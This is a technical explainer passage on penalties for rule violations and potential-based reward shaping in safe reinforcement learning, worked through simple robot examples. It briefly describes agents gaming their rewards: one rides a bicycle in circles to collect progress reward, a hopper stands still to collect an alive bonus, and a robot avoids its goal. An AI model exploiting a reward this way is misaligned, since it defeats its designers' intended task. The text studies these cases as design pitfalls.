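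The theorem doesn't cover random outcomes. The paper predicts that it would extend to disturbances if the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance does, and that penalties would make the policy worse at its task when that is impossible. It is also unknown whether a finite penalty is enough for a neural-network policy, because changing the network's estimate for an unsafe state can change its estimates for safe ones.

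### When a violation ends the episode

Simulators often stop an episode as soon as the agent breaks the rule. This can encourage violations, because the agent avoids any later negative rewards. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is 20 steps away, and the agent can break the rule in a single step, for which it receives an additional penalty p. Without discounting, the return is −20 for reaching the goal and −1 − p for breaking the rule, so the violation is optimal unless p exceeds 19. If the goal were 200 steps away, p would have to exceed 199.

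Massiani and colleagues solve a similar example exactly. A robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which is five units of time from the edge. If it drives off the edge, it earns 1 per unit of time during a fall that lasts one unit, and then breaks. A time constant τ sets the discounting, and a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. The minimum penalty is about 59 at τ = 0.2, because the agent barely takes the impact into account. It drops to 4.4 at τ = 1 but rises again to 5.4 at τ = 10. It approaches 6 as τ grows, because a far-sighted agent gives full weight to both the loss of 5 that it would avoid by driving off the edge and the reward of 1 that it would earn during the fall.

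The per-step penalty C from Thomas and colleagues removes the advantage of ending early, because a violation leads to a state where the agent loses C at every step forever. With a step cost of 1, γ = 0.99 and a violation that takes one step, their bound on C is 1.01, however far away the goal is. The simulator can still stop the episode, as long as the learner treats the violated state as worth −C/(1 − γ), or about −101.

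Another common remedy is an "alive bonus", a reward for every step without a failure. In the 20-step example, a bonus larger than the step cost would make the robot avoid the goal as well, because reaching it also ends the episode and stops the bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed these bonuses from three of their test environments so that the task reward wouldn't already encourage the robots to stay upright.

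### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that works with random outcomes and any task reward within a known range. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. They define a safe policy as one with the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state.

Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, they find the state where the two differ most in their probability of ending safely, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. The Minmax penalty is

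(r_max − r_min) · D/K,

or the largest ordinary cost of a step if that is greater. The argument for it compares the most that a policy could gain with the least that it would lose. Choosing an unsafe policy can improve the task reward by at most (r_max − r_min)D, and somewhere it raises the probability of the penalty by at least K.

Suppose the two-route robot receives −1 for each move, except that a move ending in a fall gives −p, where p is the penalty. There is no discounting and no reward for reaching the goal. The long route has an expected return of −5 and the short one −1.8 − 0.1p, so the long route is optimal when p is above 32. The diameter is 5 and the controllability is 0.1, which gives a Minmax penalty of 50.

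The penalty is sufficient here but larger than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward. The example contradicts this, since a penalty of 40 already makes the long route optimal.

In practice, the definition of controllability excludes most environments, because K is 0 when two policies are equally safe. If the robot had a third route of seven safe moves, for example, its two safe routes would have the same probability of ending safely, and the theorem would no longer apply. Comparing only policies that differ in safety would avoid this, but K would then be a gap in probabilities that the designer doesn't know, like the δ in the condition on ζ.

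The learning algorithm sets the penalty without measuring either property. It tracks the smallest and largest rewards seen and the smallest and largest values it has estimated for any state, with all four starting at zero. The penalty is the difference between the two value estimates, or the size of the most negative reward seen if that is greater, and it replaces the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. This amounts to setting K to 1. The researchers argue that the penalty will still grow in a random environment, because each accident lowers the value estimates, widening the difference.

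The estimated penalty can stop growing too early. In the example with a cost of 1 per move, the robot can always take the long route, so if a Q-learner's estimates are initialized at 0, its estimate of the starting state's value never falls below −5. The estimated penalty therefore never exceeds 5. With a penalty of 5, the short route is worth −2.3 and remains optimal, so the robot keeps falling one time in ten.

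The algorithm nevertheless worked well in the published experiments. The first used a grid with a goal, a wall and a lava square, where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own. As random actions became more frequent, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer paths. Accidents also became more frequent, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to the lava.

In a harder test, from the Safety Gym set of simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers added their learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm, and compared the result with plain TRPO and with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which enforce an explicit limit on violations. Over ten runs each, the penalty greatly reduced collisions, while the other three methods converged on short, risky runs. The robot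 trained with the penalty also earned less reward, partly because the task rewarded the robot for moving towards the goal and detours delay that progress.

### Random policies and approximate safety

All of these thresholds assume that the agent follows an optimal policy for the penalised reward. Many deep-learning algorithms optimise a slightly different objective. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are. A temperature α sets the size of this bonus. The optimal policy for this new objective chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, so every action has a nonzero probability.

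Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty gives exact safety under entropy regularisation. They prove that a large enough finite penalty gives δ-safety for any δ above zero, meaning that in any viable state, the policy chooses each fatal action with probability at most δ. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as desired to the best entropy-regularised policy that is completely safe. Like the 2021 result, the proof assumes deterministic outcomes.

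Suppose a state has one safe and one fatal action, and the safe action's value is higher by 10. At a temperature of 1, the policy chooses the fatal action with probability 0.000045. Over 10,000 visits, it has about a 36% chance of choosing that action at least once. At a temperature of 2, the probability per visit rises to 0.0067, about 150 times as high. If the robot returned to this state forever, it would have zero probability of satisfying an "always" rule that the fatal action breaks.

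The simplest remedy is to remove the randomness after training and always take the most probable action. The researchers prove that this policy is safe above a finite penalty. This penalty must still grow with the temperature, because the entropy bonus can outweigh any fixed penalty. The algorithm from Thomas and colleagues builds on soft actor-critic, so their bound on C does not guarantee exact safety for the actions it samples.

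Entropy can also make a policy more robust. A state near a cliff has fewer safe actions, so an agent that values having many options tends to stay away from the cliff. In experiments, a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot were trained without noise, then had their actions disturbed during testing. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances, although the pendulum stayed further from its target angle and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures, the hopper sometimes learned to stand still and collect its reward for staying upright.

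### When the penalty is too large

If the penalty is too large, the optimal policy can be to do nothing. Suppose the two-route robot's long route also has a 0.1% chance of a fall on the first move, and the robot can stay at the start forever for no reward. With penalty p, the long route is now worth about 0.655 − 0.001p. It is the best option when the penalty is between 1.56 and 655. Above 655, staying at the start is best, so a designer who chose 1,000 to be cautious would get a robot that never leaves.

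Sometimes no penalty makes the intended policy optimal. If the short route's risk were 0.11%, only slightly higher than the long route's, the long route would be better than the short one only for penalties above about 2,436. But for penalties above about 817, staying at the start would be better than taking either route. As the penalty increased, the optimal policy would therefore change from taking the short route to staying at the start, and the long route would never be optimal. The theorem on safe value functions avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can eliminate the risk completely.

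Large penalties can also make learning harder, even when the optimal policy is the right one. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C led to fewer violations but slower progress on the task. In the lava grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that learning took longer with larger penalties. A neural network that has to represent values in the thousands for accidents may also estimate the small differences between safe routes inaccurately.

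### Adding a safety margin

Even a well-chosen collision penalty doesn't make a robot keep its distance from obstacles. Passing one millimetre away incurs no penalty, and if each step is penalised, the best path is the shortest one, which almost touches the obstacle. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) studies this with a simulated robot arm that reaches around two pillars. The arm can't observe the pillars' widths or how far they have drifted from their usual positions.

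Hao adds a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar. At a clearance of d millimetres, the penalty is a fixed weight times ((80 − d)/80)², so it falls from its maximum at the pillar's surface to zero at 80 mm. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change the optimal path.

With the added cost, the arm kept a minimum clearance of 47.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm without it, and its path was about 19% longer. Hao trained the arm with pillars of 30 mm radius and then tested it with radii up to 55 mm. With the added cost, the arm reached its goal without a collision in more than 88% of episodes at every radius. Without it, that rate fell below 10% at the largest radius. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 to 50 instead of adding the cost produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

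A designer can build a similar margin into the formula by adding a proposition *near*, which is true within 50 mm of a pillar, and requiring *G ¬near* instead of *G ¬collision*. But the automaton would then treat a clearance of 49 mm as a violation, just like a collision, while Hao's cost increases gradually. Both margins are fixed in advance, so neither adapts if a pillar is wider than expected.

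### A constraint with a learned multiplier

A designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable risk of violation than a penalty for violations. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its return while keeping some expected quantity, such as the probability of a violation, below a limit ε. A common method replaces the limit with a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, which increases during training when the measured risk is above ε and decreases when it is below.

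For the two-route robot with ε = 0.05, the best policy chooses each route half the time, but no value of λ makes this the only optimal policy. When λ is below 1.539, the optimal policy always takes the short route, which has a 10% risk, and when λ is above 1.539, it always takes the long route, which has no risk. At exactly 1.539 the two routes tie, so every mixture of them is optimal, including mixtures that break the limit. In training, λ tends to move back and forth around 1.539 while the robot switches between routes. The average risk over training may be close to 5%, but the final policy may have a risk of 10%.

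Massiani and colleagues (2021) make the same point with a one-state example in which the only suitable penalty makes every policy equally good. Strong duality guarantees a multiplier for which at least one optimal policy also solves the constrained problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find that policy instead of another with the same value. This difficulty disappears when the permitted risk is zero and the outcomes are deterministic, because the agent then only has to stay inside the viability kernel, and any penalty above p* ensures that it does.

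If the limit is zero and some risk is unavoidable, λ increases after every accident and never decreases, because the measured risk can't drop below zero. In the example where both routes have some risk, λ would eventually pass the level at which the robot no longer leaves the start.

The cost in the constraint also has to measure what the designer intends. Many implementations discount it like the reward. At γ = 0.9, the robot that keeps its overheating battery would then have a discounted risk of only 0.122 and satisfy a limit of 0.15, even though a fire is certain.

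Experiments haven't yet shown whether a calculated penalty or a learned multiplier works better. On four simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues achieved similar or better returns than several multiplier-based methods, with far fewer violations. But their algorithm, unlike the others, also learns a model of the environment, so the penalty may not be the main reason. In the Safety Gym comparison, the constrained methods still had many collisions with their limit set to zero, the best setting the researchers found for them.

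### Ranking satisfaction above reward

If satisfying the formula ranks above task reward, as it does for the robot that patrols four rooms, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or a permitted risk, because task reward only decides between policies that are equally likely to satisfy the formula. Researchers call this a lexicographic objective because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same.

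When the transition probabilities are known, software can apply the ranking exactly. In their 2023 work on ω-regular reward machines, Hahn and colleagues compute the highest satisfaction probability from every product state and delete every action that would lower it. They then maximise the discounted reward over the remaining actions. This is enough for a safety formula, because any policy that uses only those actions minimises the probability of a violation.

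For "infinitely often" requirements, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while working and nothing while charging, and must return to its charger infinitely often. It can always earn more by delaying the first charge another step, but delaying it forever breaks the rule. The robot can get as close as it likes to the maximum return by working long enough before it starts to charge regularly.

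A learner that doesn't know the probabilities can't delete actions this way, so Hahn and colleagues convert the ranking into a single reward. Each run has two phases. In the first, the agent collects its task reward, and after every step it has a small fixed chance of moving to the second. In the second, the agent can earn only a large reward f. As in the 2018 construction, each accepting transition has a chance of ending the run, and the agent earns f when that happens. The total value is close to the task return plus f times the satisfaction probability.

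The ranking therefore still depends on a weight, f. To enforce the ranking, f must exceed roughly the largest possible difference in task return divided by the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the rest. For the two-route robot with the formula *G ¬fall*, adding f times the satisfaction probability to each return gives 0.81 + 0.9f for the short route and 0.6561 + f for the long one. The long route is better when f is above 1.539, the same threshold as for the penalty.

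In nine case studies with up to 1,254 product states, Hahn and colleagues used values of f from 10 to 500. They checked the learned policies against exact solutions computed from the models. A designer without a model could not do this, and if f were too small, the learned policy would still look successful when judged by its reward.

The ranking also lets tiny differences in risk decide the choice. Under *G ¬fall*, a robot whose routes both carry some risk should stay at the start, however valuable the task is. Adding the task to the formula solves this, because staying at the start has a satisfaction probability of 0 under *(¬fall) U goal*, "reach the goal without falling first". If the short route has a 0.11% risk of a fall and the long route 0.1%, their satisfaction probabilities are 0.9989 and 0.999, so the ranking selects the long route, even though no penalty for falling could make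 it optimal. A learner would need f above about 2,436 to make the same choice, and a lot of data to tell the two routes apart.

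## Adding shaping rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged

Shaping rewards, unlike violation penalties, are meant to help an agent learn faster without changing which policy is optimal. The two-route robot receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so early in training its rewards don't distinguish progress from wandering. A small reward for each step towards the goal would help, but an agent can learn to collect such rewards instead of doing the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for progress while training it to ride a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles.

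Potential-based shaping avoids this because the agent loses the credit for a good state when it leaves that state. Because the credit cancels in this way, no potential can make an unsafe optimal policy safe.

### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. On a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

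The agent learns from R + F, where R is the base reward. Ng and colleagues proved that R + F and R have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a run. The first N moves contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each state along the way contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and with the same power of γ both times. These terms cancel, which leaves

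γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, so the value of every run from s₀ changes by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. All policies shift by the same amount, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. The same sum from any later state s shows that the value of action a changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This shift is the same for every action in s, so the best action does not change.

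For the two-route robot, suppose the start has potential 0.5 and the midpoint of the short route has potential 0.8. The goal and the fall both end the episode and have potential 0. On a successful run along the short route, the robot receives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 on the first move and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on the second, for a discounted return of 0.4 instead of 0.9. A fall gives a return of −0.5 instead of 0. The expected return drops from 0.81 to 0.31 on the short route and from 0.6561 to 0.1561 on the long one, so the short route is still better by 0.1539.

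Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose estimates start at Φ(s). Bahrpeyma adds that the two learners behave identically if they choose actions greedily, or greedily with occasional random actions. The potential therefore works like an initial guess of each state's value, which experience gradually overwrites.

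### Why other forms have no general guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some base reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

To see why, suppose two paths lead from the same state to the same final state, and F adds a discounted total of 0.5 along one and 0.3 along the other. If the base reward totals 0.1 more on the second path, that path is optimal, but adding F makes the first path better by 0.1. To rule out such cases, F must add the same total along every path between the two states. The negative of that total is then a potential that produces F.

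The converse guarantees only that a bonus F without the potential form does harm in some environment, so it may still be harmless in a particular one. A violation penalty, for example, does not change the optimal policy if that policy was already safe. Doubling every reward also preserves the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of transformations that do so. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that using anything other than a potential requires assumptions about the rewards and transitions.

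### Conditions for potentials built from automata

A potential for a temporal-logic rule usually has to depend on the automaton state, and the proof applies unchanged to the product MDP. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states, which the automaton state summarises. The learner also needs the automaton state as an input, because otherwise the same move would earn different shaping rewards at different times and the learner could not observe why.

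The shaping reward must use the same γ as the return. Using γ′ instead adds (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward for every move, which is an ordinary reward for being in states with high potential. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 1, the extra reward is a tenth of the next state's potential. The discount can vary between states as long as the shaping reward varies with it. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) uses one discount factor for accepting states and another for the rest, as Shao and Kwiatkowska do. Its shaping reward multiplies the next state's potential by the discount that applies to that move.

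Any potential on a finite product is bounded, but a potential on an unlimited counter may not be. If Φ is 1.2ⁿ after n deliveries, the robot makes one delivery per move and γ is 0.9, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) equals 1.08ᴺ and grows without bound. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) also caps the potential, at 0.9, for a practical reason. Its agents earn 1 for reaching the goal, and the last move subtracts the potential of the state before it, so the cap ensures that the last move always earns a positive reward.

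Episodes that end need another condition, because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish if the run stops at move N, and its value depends on the final state, which depends on the agent's actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states, one with a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first choice is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with the lower base reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

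Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero for whichever state ends the episode. He had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but that doesn't work because it leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), the discounted potential of the second-to-last state, in the return. The rule also applies when a simulator stops a run at a time limit. The final state then needs a potential of zero in that run, but it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. If the learner instead treats the time limit as an interruption and adds its own estimate of the future return, it needs no adjustment, because that estimate already includes the −Φ of the final state.

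This condition also explains why an "alive bonus" is harmless in some tasks and not in others. In a task that never ends, a bonus of 0.1 on every step at γ = 0.9 is the shaping reward for a constant potential of −1. In a task that ends, the potential would have to rise to zero on the last move, making the shaping reward for that move 1 instead of 0.1. This larger reward makes up for the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. An actual alive bonus doesn't include it, so the bonus can make an agent avoid its goal.

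### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent gathers data. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward on move k is

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the potential in use at that time. The agent arrives in s′ with credit Φₖ₊₁(s′) and gives up the same amount on the next move, so the terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma lists the conditions, which include bounded potentials and a fixed potential at the end of each episode. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to an enlarged process that includes those estimates, and not automatically to the original MDP.

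Many learners store past moves and reuse them, which makes it easy to break the cancellation. If the software updates the arrival term of a stored move but keeps the old departure term, the terms no longer pair up and cancel. Müller and Kudenko keep them consistent by recomputing both with the latest potential after each update. As Bahrpeyma points out, the learner then faces a series of slightly different shaped problems, each with the right optimum, and the theorem does not show that the learner converges.

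Cai and Vasile give a positive potential to automaton states that the agent has not yet visited and zero to the others. In their example, the agent passes through three new automaton states in a row and earns the full bonus each time. Potential differences could not produce these rewards, because the second move would have to subtract the potential that the first one added. The agent can earn the full bonus three times only if a state counts as new on arrival and as already visited on departure, so that no later move subtracts the bonus. Their proof that shaping preserves the optimal policy relies on these additions and subtractions canceling. The conclusion may still hold, because the bonus shrinks to zero as the discount factors approach 1, but the theorem on potentials doesn't establish it.

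Researchers have also tried to turn arbitrary rewards into potentials. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a conversion in 2015, and Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it can change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group proposed an alternative that reduces the shaping rewards during training so that they no longer affect the optimal policy by the end. Neither method is useful for a violation penalty. If the conversion preserves the optimal policy, the penalty has no lasting effect, and if it doesn't, the designer has an ordinary penalty of unknown size.

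### Deriving a potential from the automaton

Choosing potentials by hand is difficult in a large environment, but there are several ways to calculate them from the automaton. Müller and Kudenko mention earlier work that derived potentials from automata and from LTL formulas.

One method treats the reward machine as a small decision problem and solves it by value iteration, which repeatedly sets each state's value to the highest available sum of the reward and γ times the next state's value. The calculation assumes that the agent can produce any label on the next step. For the robot that gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and taking it to the office, with γ = 0.9, the value is 1 once it has the coffee and 0.9 before. If these values are used as potentials, picking up the coffee earns a shaping reward of 0. A move that makes no progress earns −0.09 before the robot has the coffee and −0.1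 afterwards, so the robot loses reward for delay well before it first reaches the office.

This method gives no guidance for a pure safety rule. If entering the violated state gives a reward of −1 and nothing else has a reward, an agent that can choose its labels never has to enter that state. Value iteration therefore assigns 0 to every state of the alarm automaton, including "one step left", because the automaton always allows a stop, even when the real robot is moving too fast to make one.

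Another method counts the moves between automaton states. Ng and colleagues described potentials based on distances and subgoals in their original paper. For a task, a natural choice is the distance to the accepting state, with a higher potential for states closer to it. For a bad-prefix automaton, the designer can use the distance from the violated state. The alarm automaton needs at least three moves to get from idle to violated, so with 0.1 per move and γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

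| Automaton state | Potential | Shaping reward if the robot is moving | Shaping reward if it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.3 | −0.12 if the bell rings, otherwise −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Two steps left | 0.2 | −0.11 | +0.07 |
| One step left | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These shaping rewards favor stopping during the countdown and penalize driving on, yet a robot that stays idle forever loses the same discounted total as one that hears an alarm on its first move and ignores it. The idle robot loses 0.03 on every move, which adds up to 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3. The other loses 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.3 and then nothing more. Both totals equal the starting potential, as the theorem requires.

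Jiang and colleagues use more information about the environment. Their method finds the set W of state-action pairs from which the agent can keep the probability of a violation at zero. To find W, it builds the product MDP and repeatedly removes actions that could lead to a violation or to a state with no safe actions left. This requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The potential depends on both the state and the action. It is a constant C for pairs in W and can be any lower value for other pairs. In the cleaning experiment, C was 1 and the value outside W was the negative of the distance back to W. For the two-route robot and *G ¬fall*, W includes taking the long route from the start but not the short one.

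Unlike a distance in the automaton alone, W accounts for what could happen next in the environment. A cleaning robot that can still see a person may already be outside W if the person could step into a room where the robot can't follow. But Jiang and colleagues then drop the automaton state from W, so a state-action pair is included if it is safe for at least one automaton state. Under the alarm rule, driving down a corridor would be in W because it is safe when the automaton is idle, even though it breaks the rule when one step is left. They acknowledge that a potential for a general safety formula can't depend on the environment state alone, and they restrict the method to invariants, formulas such as *G ¬stairwell* that forbid certain states. Keeping the automaton state in the potential would remove the restriction.

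### Shaping with average reward

Jiang and colleagues use a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action, so the best action can change. The learned value of an action becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which means the values of actions in the same state shift by different amounts. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* gives the standard correction for discounted returns, which is to add Φ(s, a) back when choosing an action.

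Jiang and colleagues proved a similar theorem for average reward, which they describe as the first shaping framework for that setting. Their shaping reward is

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ under the base reward. There is no γ because average reward has no discounting. They define Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), where Q* contains the optimal action values for the base reward, and show that Q̂ solves a modified version of the usual equation for optimal values. The agent then chooses the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which is the action with the highest Q*. The proof first shows that shaping does not alter the average reward of the optimal policy, because the terms cancel along its runs and the remainder disappears when divided by the number of steps. The agent doesn't know a* in advance, so the software uses its current estimate.

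The paper calls Q̂ the unique solution, but adding the same constant to every value gives another solution. The error is harmless because the constant does not change which action is best.

The theorem recovers the original optimal policy, but as Jiang and colleagues emphasise, that policy may not be optimal for the shaped reward. In a simple example, a robot has one state and two actions. Action *a* earns 1 and has potential 0, while action *b* earns 0.5 and has potential −1, perhaps because it violates some advice. Always choosing *b* earns a shaped reward of 0.5 + 0 − (−1) = 1.5 per step, compared with 1 for *a*. An ordinary learner that maximised the shaped reward would therefore always choose *b*, the discouraged action. The corrected learner chooses *a*, because adding the potentials back cancels the bonus for *b*. A designer who uses a safety potential from this paper without the correction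 could end up rewarding violations.

The correction also explains how the advice speeds up learning. If all the estimates Q̂ start at 0, the agent at first chooses the action with the highest potential, which is in W if W includes any action in that state. As the estimates improve, the base reward comes to determine the agent's choices.

### Accurate and inaccurate advice

Jiang and colleagues compared shaping with plain R-learning, a standard average-reward algorithm, and with R-learning behind a shield. They tested advice that fitted the task and advice that conflicted with it:

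| Task and advice | When the advice was accurate | When it was inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, "stay in the kitchen" | Trash appeared only in the kitchen. The shield was best from the start, and shaping soon caught up. | Some of the corridor also needed cleaning. The shielded robot missed it, and shaping found a better policy. |
| Cleaning, "keep the human in sight" | Trash appeared only near the human. The shield outperformed both other methods throughout. | The corridor also needed regular cleaning. Shaping found the best policy and the shield did not. |
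| Balancing a pole on a cart, "stay in the scoring range" | Shaping and the shield both did much better than plain learning, which failed in most trials. | The advice gave a range that was too narrow. The shield earned less than shaping. |
| 6 × 6 grid, "move only down or right" | The shield was best. | A wall blocked some of the recommended paths. The shield fell short of the best average reward, and shaping still learned faster than plain learning. |

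In the grid, the potential derived from the formula performed about as well as a hand-designed one based on distance to the target. This supports the claim that a formula can replace manual design, at least for simple advice.

The results are less informative about safety because Jiang and colleagues plot average reward and do not report how often each learner violated the formula. Also, advice counts as accurate in these experiments if the reward-maximising policy already follows it, so the reward and the rule conflict only in the tests with inaccurate advice.

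Shaping doesn't prevent unsafe random actions during training. In the accurate version of the human-in-sight task, neither shaping nor plain learning reached the best average reward within 100,000 steps, because both kept choosing some actions at random and occasionally lost sight of the human. The shield blocked the actions that would have lost sight of the human.

The shields and potentials were also approximate. Jiang and colleagues had no full model of the cart, so they estimated its next position from its current speed. In the cleaning task, they used a fixed value of −6 when the human was out of sight. A bad approximation matters less for shaping than for a shield, because the learner can eventually learn to act against the shaping.

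### The refunded penalty

A designer might put the violation penalty into the potential, hoping to keep both the penalty's benefit and the theorem's guarantee. Let Φ be 0 while the rule holds and −p once the robot has broken it. Suppose that a fallen robot stays where it is forever, that the episode does not end when it falls, and that γ is 0.9.

The robot receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−p) − 0 = −0.9p when it falls. Every later move starts and ends in a violated state, so it earns 0.9 × (−p) − (−p) = +0.1p. Discounted back to the moment of the fall, these later rewards are worth 0.09p + 0.081p + 0.0729p + …, which adds up to 0.9p and cancels the penalty. With p = 10, the robot's discounted running total is −9 straight after the fall, about −3.1 ten moves later and about −0.05 fifty moves later.

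The short route therefore still has a return of 0.81 and remains optimal. A larger p makes no difference, because the refund grows in proportion. Once the learner's estimates are accurate, it values the violated state at +p, which exactly offsets the penalty for entering it.

If the fall ends the episode, no later moves can return the penalty. But the theorem requires the final state to have a potential of zero, so the fall earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and there is no penalty to return. A designer who keeps the final potential at −p gets a penalty of 0.9p that is never returned. This can make the long route optimal, but only because it breaks the condition that Grześ identified. Using the wrong discount factor in the shaping reward has a similar effect. With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in place of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the fall earns −p and later moves earn nothing.

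| After a fall | Total shaping reward for the fall | Return of the short route | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run continues forever | −0.9p + 0.9p = 0 | 0.81 | Short |
| The episode ends, final potential 0 | 0 | 0.81 | Short |
| The episode ends, final potential −p | −0.9p | 0.81 − 0.09p | Long if p is above 1.71 |
| The run continues, shaping reward omits γ | −p | 0.81 − 0.1p | Long if p is above 1.539 |

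In the last two rows the designer has an ordinary violation penalty, with a threshold that depends on the environment like any other.

Time limits can hide the problem. Suppose the robot falls on its first move, the simulator stops the run after 51 moves, and the software leaves the final potential at −p. The refund then falls short by 0.9⁵¹ × p, or about 0.0046p. This shortfall is negligible when p = 10, but at p = 1,000 it is 4.6, which reduces the short route's return to about 0.35 and makes the long route optimal. A designer could conclude from this test that large potentials enforce safety, then see the effect vanish after extending the time limit.

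The same argument applies to any potential, so if adding shaping makes the optimal policy safer, the implementation must have broken one of the theorem's conditions. The remedy is to put the safety requirement into the base objective and use the potential only to speed up learning. For example, adding a penalty of 2 for falling to the base objective reduces the short route's return to 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, so the long route becomes optimal at 0.6561. Shaping that meets these conditions then preserves the safe optimum. It likewise preserves whatever optimum the underlying reward has when the formula is the whole objective, as in Cai and Vasile's work.

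### Shaping a cost that has a limit

Shaping can also cause problems when safety is a constraint. Suppose an episode has an undiscounted cost of 1 if the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and the designer limits the expected cost to 0.05. Violations are rare, so the learner gets little information about which actions are risky. Shaping the cost with a potential that estimates the risk in each state would provide earlier warnings.

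If every episode ends in a state with zero potential, then by Grześ's identity the shaped cost of every policy is its true cost minus Φ(start). This shift preserves the order of the policies, but it can change which policies satisfy a constraint with a fixed limit. With Φ(start) = 0.5, the constraint "shaped cost at most 0.05" allows any policy with a true cost of up to 0.55, so a policy that breaks the rule in more than half of all episodes could satisfy the constraint.

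For the two-route robot, the short route has a true cost of 0.1 but a shaped cost of −0.4, so it easily passes a test it should fail. A learner with a Lagrange multiplier would measure costs below the limit, reduce the multiplier towards zero and pursue the task reward while ignoring the constraint. The opposite error, which occurs with Φ(start) = −0.5, is easier to notice. Even a perfectly safe policy then has a shaped cost of 0.5, so no policy meets the limit and the multiplier keeps growing.

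The designer can correct this by also subtracting Φ(start) from the limit, which gives 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. If episodes begin in different states, the designer subtracts the average starting potential instead. A simpler alternative is to use the shaped cost for learning and the unshaped cost for adjusting the multiplier and testing the policy. Software that rounds negative costs up to zero would break the cancellation, because some shaped costs have to be negative.

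Without discounting, the potential must be zero at the end of even a long run. A run that stops after a million steps still has a leftover term Φ(s_N), because no discount factor has reduced it.

### Training and approximately optimal policies

The theorem concerns only which policies are optimal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow, for instance by steering exploration away from useful parts of the environment. For a safety rule, exploration also determines how many violations occur during training.

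A good potential can reduce early violations. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential of −p in the violated states has the same effect as starting the learner with a low estimate of those states, so it avoids them at first. But this protection wears off if the base reward makes the short route optimal, so a robot's caution early in training doesn't show that its final policy will be safe. Each fall gives the learner more evidence of the refund, its estimates approach their true values, and it comes to prefer the short route.

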